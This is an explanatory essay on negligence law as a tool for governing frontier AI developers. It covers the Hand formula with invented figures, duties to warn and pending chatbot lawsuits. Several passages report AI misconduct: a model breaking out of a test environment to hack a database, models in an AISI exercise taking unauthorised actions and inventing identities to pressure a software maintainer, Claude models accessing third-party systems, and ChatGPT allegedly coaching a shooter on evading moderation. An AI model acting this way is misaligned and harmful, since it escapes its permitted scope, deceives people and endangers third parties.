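# The standard of care as a tool for governing frontier AI

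## Negligence law and the meaning of reasonable care

Tort law lets an injured person sue for money or other redress. Its standard of care is the level of caution it demands of anyone whose activity may hurt others, which in most cases is "reasonable care". Courts seldom define the phrase much further in advance. After someone gets hurt, a court decides whether the defendant was careful enough in the circumstances, and its decision becomes a guide for the next case. The same standard applies to motorists, landlords, railways, chemical plants and companies that build artificial intelligence.

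Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A few American states require them to publish safety policies and report serious incidents, but no American statute spells out how careful they must be at each step of their work. Negligence, the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, therefore applies by default. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. State judges have made most of American negligence law, so the details vary across the fifty states, but the core is much the same everywhere and close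 to the English law it descends from.

### What a frontier developer does

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Its behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical weights, which no engineer writes by hand. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how developers set them. In pre-training, a learning algorithm feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this across much of the text on the internet. The resulting model can do little except continue a text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewards successful outputs, to teach it to reason through problems, follow instructions and refuse some requests, such as those for advice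 on making weapons.

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, and for bad tendencies, such as encouraging a suicidal user. A known weakness of these tests is that a little extra fine-tuning, or software added around the model, can considerably raise its performance on a task. A developer may therefore not learn everything a model can do until outsiders have had it for a while.

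Developers also use their strongest models internally, mainly for AI research. These models can harm people outside the company before they are released. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's online database.

Most frontier models are released in closed form. Users send requests through a website or a programming interface while the weights stay with the developer, which can watch for misuse, cut off an account or correct a fault. In an open release, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. Outsiders can then study the model closely, which helps safety research, but they can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Some releases fall in between. Anthropic, for example, gave one powerful recent model to selected parties, including those responsible for critical infrastructure, before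 releasing it more widely. A plaintiff might find carelessness in inadequate testing, a rushed launch, faulty containment or poor security around the weights.

### The four elements of a negligence claim

Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a powerful model without carefully checking how criminals might misuse it and without effective safeguards. Within months, someone uses the model to build a computer worm that he could not have built without it, and the worm does millions of dollars of damage. A business whose machines the worm wrecked sues the developer. To win, the business must establish duty, breach, causation and damage, and prove that the facts behind them are more likely than not to be true.

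A duty of care is a legal obligation to take care towards a given person or group, and the judge decides whether one exists. American courts define it broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, observes that in most negligence cases nobody contests that a duty exists. Several of the exceptions concern harm that a third party inflicts. Car dealers, for instance, have no duty to check that their customers hold valid driving licences. The developer in the worm case would ask the judge for a similar ruling, and it is not yet clear how courts will respond.

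Breach means falling below the standard of care. In the United States, a jury usually decides whether a developer did so, after hearing evidence about what the developer did and what else it could have done. The judge can decide the question instead only if the evidence is so one-sided that reasonable jurors could not disagree.

Causation, which is also normally a question for the jury, has two parts. The business must show that it would not have suffered the damage but for the developer's carelessness, which here means that better safeguards would have stopped this criminal. It must also show proximate cause, meaning that the harm was not too remote or unforeseeable a result of that carelessness. A criminal's intervention can break the chain of causation, but the modern trend is to allow this only where the defendant could not have foreseen the intervention. Developers that publish warnings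 about the misuse of their own models will struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen it. Choi gives even less weight to the argument that the model itself is the intervening actor. A developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible, even if nobody could have predicted the exact harm.

Damage means an actual injury of a kind the law recognises, mainly bodily harm or damage to property. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has no one to compensate. Likewise, a developer that releases a dangerous model owes no damages if the model causes no such injury. Where there is an injury, the jury decides the amount of damages.

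English courts use the same elements, but *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing*, a study of English negligence law, notes that judges sitting alone try the vast majority of civil cases. An English judge gives reasons for finding a defendant careless, which other companies can learn from. An American jury usually returns a verdict without reasons, so the next developer learns who won and how much but has to guess which missing precaution decided the case.

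The duty of care determines whether the defendant had to be careful towards the plaintiff at all, and the standard of care determines how careful. A ruling on duty reaches much further than a finding on breach. If a state's highest court held that developers owe no duty to the victims of criminal misuse, every such claim in that state would fail, however careless the developer, whereas a jury's finding that one developer met the standard of care defeats only the claim before it.

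Negligence also differs from strict liability and products liability. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. American courts apply that rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas, and are reluctant to add more. Products liability applies to sellers of defective products. Some of its tests ignore fault and others are close to ordinary negligence, although people often describe it as strict. Whether it applies to AI models depends on whether they count as "products", and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly settled that question for software. On his reading, negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, although many scholars would like strict liability to replace it.

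### The reasonable person and the well-informed defendant

Reasonable care is the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the defendant's circumstances. The test is objective. The jury compares what the defendant did with what that person would have done, and the defendant's sincere belief that it was doing enough is no defence. A newly licensed teenager, for example, has to drive as carefully as everybody else. Choi applies the same test to AI modellers. Every modeller, from the unpaid hobbyist to the paid expert, would have to know the concepts that a reasonably prudent modeller knows, and could not plead ignorance of a common technique. Industry practice is important evidence of what care is reasonable, but matching the rest of the industry is not enough if the whole industry is lax.

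The circumstances include the defendant's line of work. A jury might expect an AI modeller to have the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, but expect someone who cleans training data to know only what a high school or college graduate would. The type of model and its use matter too, so reasonable care for a self-driving car may be very different from reasonable care for a chatbot. For some defendants the law sets a different standard. Common carriers, such as railways that take passengers, owe a heightened degree of care, and courts measure doctors and lawyers mainly against the customs of their profession. Ordinary reasonable care is the default for now, though Choi thinks the professional standard arguably suits AI developers better while their methods are changing so fast.

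Courts judge a company as if it knew at least what a reasonable company would know. If it actually knows more, it must act on that knowledge too. A driver who has heard that the bridge ahead is icy, for example, must slow down even if other drivers could not have known about the ice.

For frontier developers this may prove the most demanding part of the standard, because they hold most of the information about their own models. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of them had reached that point. After such a finding, OpenAI could hardly defend a weak safeguard by showing that an ordinary software company would not have suspected the danger. The rule also narrows a concession in Choi's account. Choi would not expect the reasonable modeller to adopt cutting-edge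 research that has yet to reach established practice. A developer whose own staff did the research is differently placed, since it already knows of the hazard and perhaps of the remedy. (It also has some reason not to look for hazards in the first place, a side effect of tort liability that Ramakrishnan finds disturbing.)

### The Hand formula

A developer can't determine from any of this how much testing is enough or how long to hold back a release. The best-known attempt to define "reasonable" more precisely is the Hand formula, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if its cost is less than the expected harm it would prevent.

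On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored at the end of a pier in New York Harbor, with five other barges tied up outside her. She was loaded with flour that belonged to the United States. Two men from a tug that was about to move another barge readjusted the mooring lines badly, and the barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, the tanker's propeller broke a hole in the barge's bottom, and she sank. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her attendant, the bargee, had left at five o'clock the previous afternoon. The barge's owner wanted compensation, and the appeals court had to decide whether the owner had itself been careless in leaving her unattended.

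Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, wrote that the owner's duty was a function of three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury, or loss (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Liability depends on whether

B < P × L.

Hand put no figures on the terms of his formula. He reasoned that the harbour was crowded, that wartime traffic was constantly shifting barges, and that someone working in haste might well be careless. He therefore thought it fair to require a man on board during the working hours of daylight. He left open whether it was fair to require one at night, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The formula thus began as a test of how well a victim had looked after its own property. Later judges and scholars,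 above all the judge and legal economist Richard Posner, made it a general test of negligence.

Taken literally, P × L is the total expected harm. Comparing that total with the burden of a single precaution usually overstates the precaution's benefit, since few precautions remove a risk completely. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, therefore reads P as how much the precaution reduces the probability of injury. Some precautions make an accident less severe rather than less likely, so they reduce L instead. In either case, the benefit of a precaution is the expected harm without it minus the expected harm with it.

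Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, applies the Hand test to a railway whose trains have a 50% chance each year of starting a crop fire. A fire costs $200,000 on average, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Electrifying the line would end the fires but cost $200,000 a year, twice what it would save. Spark arresters would cost $35,000 a year and lower the chance of a fire to 30%, reducing the expected loss by $40,000. The railway is therefore negligent if it omits the spark arresters, but not if it declines to electrify.

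Once a company has taken one precaution, a further one is justified only if it costs less than the remaining expected loss it would prevent. *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2005) gives an example in which an accident has a 10% probability and would cost $1,000, so the expected loss is $100. The injurer can prevent it entirely for $60, or the victim can halve its probability for $40. If neither has done anything, the injurer is careless, because $60 is less than $100. If the victim has already spent the $40, the expected loss is only $50, and it makes no sense to demand that the injurer spend $60 to remove it. Similarly, how much more an AI developer must do depends partly on what its customers and the operators of systems that criminals attack have already done.

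Precautions that aren't worth buying individually can be worth buying together. In another of Pandya's examples, spark arresters cost a railway $50,000 and save $40,000, while a water tank for dousing fires costs $15,000 and saves $12,500. Together they cost $65,000 but save $89,500 because they work well in combination, so a plaintiff can argue that the railway should have bought both. Filters that block most dangerous requests and staff who track persistent attackers might interact similarly.

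### An invented example

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a company is about to release a model that criminals could use to attack a power grid. Without special safeguards, there is a 0.5% chance each year of an attack that does $10 billion of harm. A misuse filter, software that detects and blocks dangerous requests, costs $20 million a year and cuts the chance to 0.2%. The filter therefore reduces the expected loss by $30 million a year (0.3% of $10 billion). Because it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, omitting it is negligent.

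The company's engineers then propose delaying the release for more testing. The delay would cost $400 million and cut the year's chance of harm by a further 0.1 percentage points. That would prevent only $10 million of expected loss, so the company can release on schedule without being negligent. Even a delay that removed all the remaining risk would prevent only $20 million of expected loss. Most of the $400 million is lost profit, which counts as part of the burden because Pandya defines the cost of a precaution as its price plus any gain the defendant gives up by taking it.

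The answer changes with the size of the harm.

| Added precaution | Cost | Cut in yearly chance | Loss prevented if the harm is $10 billion | If $200 billion | If $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter | $20 million | 0.3 points | $30 million | $600 million | $3 billion |
| Release delay, on top of the filter | $400 million | 0.1 points | $10 million | $200 million | $1 billion |

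At a harm of $1 trillion, the delay prevents $1 billion of expected loss, two and a half times its $400 million cost, so skipping it is negligent. The delay breaks even at a harm of $400 billion. Each precaution needs its own test, as the $200 billion column shows. At that level of harm, the filter and the delay together cost $420 million and prevent $800 million of expected loss, but the filter accounts for $600 million of that reduction. The delay costs $400 million and prevents only the remaining $200 million.

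Ramakrishnan gives a similar example, in which three safety regimes costing $10 million, $50 million and $200 million reduce the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%, respectively. Moving from the second regime to the third costs an extra $150 million and reduces expected harm by $800 million. When the potential harm is that large, even small reductions in its probability justify a great deal of spending.

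The probability is the hard part to estimate because no such catastrophe has ever happened. Suppose the developer's expert testifies that the true figures are a tenth of those above, so that the filter cuts the chance from 0.05% to 0.02%. With a $10 billion harm, the filter then prevents $3 million of expected loss, and the company was right to leave it out. The plaintiff's expert puts the figures ten times higher than those above, at 5% and 2%, so the filter prevents $300 million. The jury has to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, with no record of past accidents to check them against. With a $1 trillion harm, the disagreement matters less for the filter, which prevents $300 million even on the low estimate. But it still determines whether the delay passes the test. The delay saves $100 million on the low estimate and fails, while on the high estimate it saves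 $10 billion and passes.

The usual test considers the burden a precaution places on the defendant, but not the burden it places on others. Perry (2024) objects with the case of a bus that could slow down at a cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of expected injury. If the passengers are medical staff whose late arrival would cost patients $480, the full cost of slowing down is $530, more than it saves, yet under the usual test the driver is still careless for not slowing down. Delaying an AI model may likewise keep a diagnostic tool from patients, or a security tool from the people who defend power grids. An overcautious filter similarly burdens users every day by mistakenly refusing their requests. If those refusals cost users more than $10 million a year, the filter in the invented example would also fail on Perry's accounting.

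### How liability is supposed to make developers careful

Damages compensate a victim after the event, so negligence law can help govern AI only if the prospect of paying them changes what developers do beforehand. The argument that it does assumes that developers foresee liability and take it into account when deciding how much to spend on safety. It also assumes that courts hold a developer liable if it left out a precaution that was worth taking, and not otherwise. If both assumptions hold, taking reasonable care costs less than paying damages, and a company that only wants to keep its costs down will take reasonable care even without inspections.

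In the invented example, a company without the filter faces a 0.5% chance each year of owing $10 billion in damages, or $50 million a year on average. If it spends $20 million on the filter, it has taken reasonable care and owes no damages even if an attack happens, so the filter saves it money. Skipping the delay exposes it to no liability, so it does not spend $400 million on that. A selfish company therefore takes exactly the precautions that the formula requires.

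The first premise is plausible because large companies employ lawyers to foresee liability. Ramakrishnan points out that under a negligence rule, a general counsel can tell the firm's leaders that matching or exceeding best practice in testing and safeguards will give them some protection. He also cites a summary of empirical studies in which the reputational harm from litigation deterred companies more effectively than the money they lost. There is little direct evidence about frontier developers. Anthropic held back a powerful model in 2026 because of its hacking abilities, and Ramakrishnan suggests that exposure to tort suits may be part of the reason the industry takes such risks seriously, but a company could have made the same decision for other reasons. Companies also have to look far ahead. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can pass between the filing of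 a claim and the final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before then, so developers have few rulings to show them what courts expect.

The second premise is weaker, because courts make mistakes. Weil argues that even small errors substantially distort how much care people take, even when courts are too harsh as often as they are too lenient. A developer that fears a mistaken verdict may withhold capabilities that it had good reason to offer, although judges can limit this by dismissing weak claims early. The need to prove causation weakens the premise further. In the invented example, the filter would have stopped three attacks in five, so victims with only those figures as evidence could still argue that it would more likely than not have saved them. The delay would have stopped only half of the remaining attacks, so in the $1 trillion case a developer could wrongly skip the delay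 and still escape liability if its victims had no other evidence.

Even a perfectly applied formula does not always produce the cheapest set of precautions. Feldman and Kim show this with a game-theoretic model of the barge case. In their example, the cheapest solution is for the injurer alone to take precautions, at a total cost of $60. If the victim acts first and spends $40, the injurer is excused and $50 of risk remains, for a total of $90.

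Where the premises hold, negligence law gives developers an incentive to take reasonable care, but no more than that. After the filter is in place, a 0.2% annual chance of a $10 billion harm remains. That is an expected loss of $20 million a year, which falls on strangers and which the careful developer never pays for. Weil objects that people therefore engage in too much risky activity, however carefully they do it. The prospect of paying damages also deters a company much less when they would exceed everything it owns. The deterrence argument is strongest for precautions like the filter, which are cheap compared with the harm and easy to explain to a jury.

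### Whether reasonable care is a calculation

This version of the claim that liability tracks carelessness assumes that courts define carelessness roughly as the Hand formula does. But as Pandya acknowledges, judges do not typically instruct juries to use the formula. They tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, without asking them to calculate anything. Hand himself cautioned, in a case two years after *Carroll Towing*, that the variables are hard to estimate precisely.

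Many tort theorists go further and deny that the formula describes reasonable care even roughly. Benjamin Zipursky, in *Sleight of Hand*, grants that the cost of a precaution and the likelihood and severity of injury often bear on whether to take it, but says this is "a far cry" from showing what due care means in American law. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, objects on grounds of justice. People generally think it wrong to impose substantial risks on others, without their acceptance, merely for one's own benefit, even if that benefit is greater than the others' potential loss. On this view, weighing the company's $400 million in the invented example against the risk to someone else's life does not settle whether the company took reasonable care.

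Some critics propose a rival test. In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, Keating (2018) discusses "feasible risk reduction", which some statutes prescribe and which requires a company to reduce a risk as far as it can without ending the activity. Under this test, a developer that could survive the delay would have to accept it. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, whom Keating is answering, argue that no theory of human well-being justifies such a rule. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* keeps Hand's variables but compares them person by person. It draws on a cigarette lighter case in which the plaintiff, Calles, argued that childproofing would have cost each buyer a few cents, while the expected loss to a buyer with children was orders of magnitude higher. A $400 million delay spread over 200 million users costs each user two dollars, and whether that is too much would depend on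 how heavily the risk falls on particular people.

In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case in which a cricket ball struck a woman just outside her home, Lord Reid thought it wrong to consider how difficult it would have been to prevent the accident. He said that a club should not play on a ground at all if it cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. He still decided for the defendants, because the chance of injury was extremely small. His approach could help or hurt an AI developer. A court would not consider the expense of a delay, but it might also regard a 0.2% chance of harm as too slight to require any precautions, unless the scale of the harm made up for the low probability.

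Defenders of the formula can reply to the point about juries that the balancing happens even when no one writes down the algebra. *Reasonable Precaution* cites the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, for the observation that judges in a large majority of jurisdictions have accepted the weighing of risks against benefits. Lawyers argue in the same terms. The plaintiff's lawyer tells the jury that the defendant left out a cheap precaution that would have worked, and the defence answers that it was expensive or useless. Even AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a commentary that doubts whether courts are equipped to regulate AI, lists the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the potential harm and the burden of adequate safeguards among the things a court considers.

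The theorists' objections are harder to answer, but they disagree with the formula only in some cases. A developer that left out the misuse filter would be at fault under Wright's principle and the feasibility test, just as it would be under the formula. Those two standards would often require more than the formula does when a precaution is expensive, as the delay is. Perry's concern for people who lose the benefit of a product is a reason to require less, especially where a safeguard blocks a lot of legitimate use. A developer would be prudent to treat the formula as a minimum. If it omits a precaution that was plainly cheaper than the harm, few people will defend it in court or in the law reviews. It may still lose if it omits an expensive precaution after applying the formula correctly, because the jurors will not have been asked to make the same calculation and may dislike a company that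 did.

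## Who is owed care when an AI model causes harm

A developer is liable for carelessly injuring someone only if it owed that person a duty of care, and judges use this requirement to keep whole classes of claims from reaching juries. A company nearly always owes this duty to people it could have expected its own activity to physically injure. The duty is less certain when a criminal caused the injury, when the company only knew of a danger and failed to warn of it, or when the victim suffered only financial or emotional harm. Many of the early lawsuits against AI developers involve at least one of these situations.

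### Foreseeable victims

A defendant owes care to the people its conduct foreseeably endangers. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (New York, 1928), railway guards helping a man onto a moving train dislodged his parcel. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales farther down the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. She lost her case because the guards had no reason to think that a small parcel wrapped in newspaper threatened a woman standing so far away. They had therefore breached no duty to her, even if they had been careless with the man's belongings.

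The defendant does not have to know who the victim will be. A motorist owes care to whoever is crossing the road, and a company that handles computer worms owes it to the owner of any machine the worm could infect. Jurors consider foreseeability again when they decide breach and proximate cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable" and note that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because they think it unfair to make the defendant pay.

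### Careless testing

Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who prompt a new model to write a sophisticated computer worm to test whether it can. The worm exploits a hole in the company's containment measures and spreads to millions of machines. The victims should have little trouble showing that the company owed them a duty of care. The company made the worm itself, no criminal intervened to cause the damage, and a worm would obviously hurt owners of vulnerable computers. The parties would instead argue about breach, meaning whether the containment was good enough.

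Something similar happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. To measure what the models were capable of, AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and left internet access on, so the models did not have to break out as the imaginary worm did. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

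AISI designed and ran the exercise, so it has the clearest duty, both to the maintainer and to anyone who might have installed the corrupted software. *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) is a close parallel in English law. Young offenders escaped from officers who were supposed to be supervising them and damaged a yacht moored nearby, and the House of Lords held that the officers could owe its owner a duty of care. Anthropic probably owed care to the same people as AISI did, because it built the model and let AISI run it without filters. Anthropic could answer that it had entrusted the model to an expert tester that controlled the conditions. That may be a good argument that it took reasonable care, but it is a weaker argument that it had no duty.

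There is also evidence of breach. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had built no real-time monitoring for the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to infer incorrectly that it could not solve the task within its permitted scope.

Even so, nobody has a negligence claim unless some damage is found, and AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm. The maintainer's wasted time would not be enough. Ramakrishnan discusses a model that repeatedly enters someone's online database and damages nothing, but forces the owner to spend heavily on investigating the threat. Citing *Intel v. Hamidi*, a 2003 California Supreme Court decision, he concludes that tort law gives that owner no remedy. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had wrecked other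 people's computers, the same carelessness could have led to large claims.

Incidents like this one make later ones easier to foresee. Anthropic has reported four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. It found three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and discovered in August that the search had missed a fourth, from January 2026. A developer that now gives a capable hacking model an open internet connection can hardly claim that it did not foresee harm to outsiders.

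### Deliberate misuse

A developer's duty is less certain when a criminal uses its model to cause the harm. In the first section's example, a criminal used a released model to write a worm. The judge could rule that the developer had no duty to guard against such crimes, which would end the case before the court considered causation.

Judges do this mainly to protect ordinary commerce. Ramakrishnan quotes the Restatement's example of an eye-catching roadside display. Some motorists will foreseeably look at it and drive badly, but courts hesitate to let a jury decide each time whether the advertiser should have put it up. For similar reasons, some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from suits over shootings, while others have let such suits proceed. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to divide over AI developers in the same way.

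Two examples from Ramakrishnan show why some limit on liability is attractive. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a model makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to far more people. Few would want either developer to be liable merely because its model was useful to a criminal. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued for a much broader exemption, with liability for specific applications but not for the general-purpose models they are built on. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse "indefensible", but he accepts that courts may often need to narrow the duty to avoid suppressing useful capabilities or exposing developers to risks they cannot insure.

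A court could draw the line based on what the developer knew about the particular danger. Tutoring and email help everybody, and the developer cannot practically identify the thieves in advance. A model that can build a working worm for someone who could not otherwise write one is different, especially if the developer's own tests showed this and a filter would have stopped most attempts. The same reasoning helps when others modify a model. If a university obtains a model's weights and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, Ramakrishnan doubts that the original developer should pay for the misdiagnoses unless it had reason to suspect the university would be careless.

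### Rescue, warning and *Tarasoff*

The common law does not generally require anyone to rescue a stranger. A strong swimmer who watches a man drown owes the man's family no damages if the swimmer did nothing to put him in the water. People also usually have no duty to control a third party or to warn others about that person's plans.

Lawyers can argue that the same AI case falls on either side of this rule. If a chatbot helped a killer, the developer's product added to the danger, and the plaintiff can rely on the ordinary duty of care, subject to the limits on liability for misuse. If the developer only learned of the plan by reading the killer's messages, its position is more like the swimmer's. The plaintiff then needs an exception, and the most important one applies to anyone with a special relationship to the victim or the dangerous person, such as a jailer's to a prisoner.

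In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court extended that exception to psychotherapists. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapists that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They decided that he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police, who released him because he seemed rational and promised to avoid her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that now impose such a duty on therapists, 17 that permit them to warn without requiring it, and four with neither rule. In California, a therapist satisfies the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both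 the victim and the police.

Lior favours a narrow version of this duty for AI companies. Like therapists, these companies may learn that a user is dangerous when nobody else knows it. They have less reason to keep quiet, because they owe users less confidentiality than therapists owe patients. The duty would also let a court judge what a company's staff did after an alert, without deciding whether the model was a defective product.

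But even trained therapists predict violence poorly, and a company's reviewers may have no clinical training at all. Poddar named his victim, whereas someone who rants to a chatbot about violence may have no particular target. The number of users also makes errors a much bigger problem. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning a murder, and its detector catches all 50 but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 innocent users. It would flag about 50,000 innocent people, a thousand for each would-be murderer. Sending all those names to the police would invade many people's privacy and probably bury the useful warnings.

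Lior would therefore start with accounts that automated systems have already flagged. That reduces the surveillance, but it could encourage companies to look less closely, since a company that never reviews an alarming account never gains the knowledge that creates the duty. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. *Tarasoff* gives them a basis for doing so, because its duty covers dangers that a therapist should have recognised, even if the therapist did not. But applying that part of the rule to a chatbot company would in effect require it to monitor its users.

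### The chatbot lawsuits

American defendants usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the suit. To rule on that request, the judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. If the judge lets the case continue, the allegations remain unproven.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* reached that stage first. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot companion service, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including the negligence claim. Ramakrishnan treats the order as early evidence that such cases will be able to reach a jury. Garcia's case never did, because Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related suits. The order shows that one trial judge found the claim legally plausible.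 It does not establish that either company was careless or bind other courts.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine blame ChatGPT for his suicide. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but that no meaningful intervention followed. A father filed *Gavalas v. Google*, which concerns Google's Gemini chatbot, in March 2026. According to Lior, the complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks but that the company never restricted it, even after he uploaded photographs of knives.

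Both young men used the product, so their families do not have to show that the company owed care to a stranger, but the estate of Suzanne Adams does. Adams was an elderly woman in Connecticut whose son killed her and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in California in December 2025. According to the law firm WSHB, the estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions and failed to direct him to mental health services. If that is true, the estate has an answer to the rule about rescue, because it is complaining about what the chatbot told him as well as OpenAI's silence.

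The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University makes a comparable argument in a suit alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan his attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing his plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Those points would answer a claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone, but they answer less fully the claim that its product assisted him. For that claim, the question is whether OpenAI should have foreseen that some users would seek help with a shooting, not whether it knew of this gunman's plans.

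Florida itself sued OpenAI in June 2026, the first state to do so. It alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failed to warn users of its dangers. The state's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation connected with the university shooting. The civil suit depends largely on what OpenAI told the public, so the state may be able to win without showing that OpenAI owed care to any particular victim.

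### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at a school, injured about two dozen others and shot herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of what she had been writing. It considered telling the police but decided not to. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not discover until after the shooting.

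Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports the victims' allegations against OpenAI. Seven families sued in April and another 30 plaintiffs in September, and the cases are now before a federal court in San Francisco. According to one complaint, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged an account for "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs allege that the company's investigators then reviewed the conversations, found a credible threat against real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They argue that reasonable care required OpenAI to follow that recommendation.

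Press reports support part of this. Edelson PC, which also represents these plaintiffs, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police. OpenAI has said that the activity did not meet its threshold for contacting them, which was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It has also defended a high threshold, arguing that referring users to the police too readily could distress young people when officers arrive unannounced.

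The September complaints go further, alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified the decision. The complaints make at least part of this allegation "on information and belief", lawyers' phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says it is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and denies that public relations played any part in it. No court has decided who is right. The answer would matter to a jury, because a difficult judgement by trained investigators is easier to defend as reasonable than a decision to overrule them to protect the company's image.

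The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, summarises the usual rule for such claims. A person is liable for giving substantial assistance or encouragement to someone else's breach of duty, or for substantially assisting a harmful result while breaching a duty of their own. The plaintiffs' claim depends on what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. The magazine *Mother Jones* has reported that ChatGPT advised her on evading OpenAI's moderation and explained how to make a 3D-printed gun.

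In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It argues that any litigation belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). If the court agrees, it may send the plaintiffs to Canada without deciding whether an American developer has a duty to warn.

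A less redacted version of OpenAI's arguments became public on December 7. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, and says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs claim that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to obtain violent content. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version and turned to other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

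Judge Jacqueline Corley ruled in early December that most of the chat records should be made public. That ruling did not decide whether OpenAI owed the victims anything, and the motions to dismiss were still pending.

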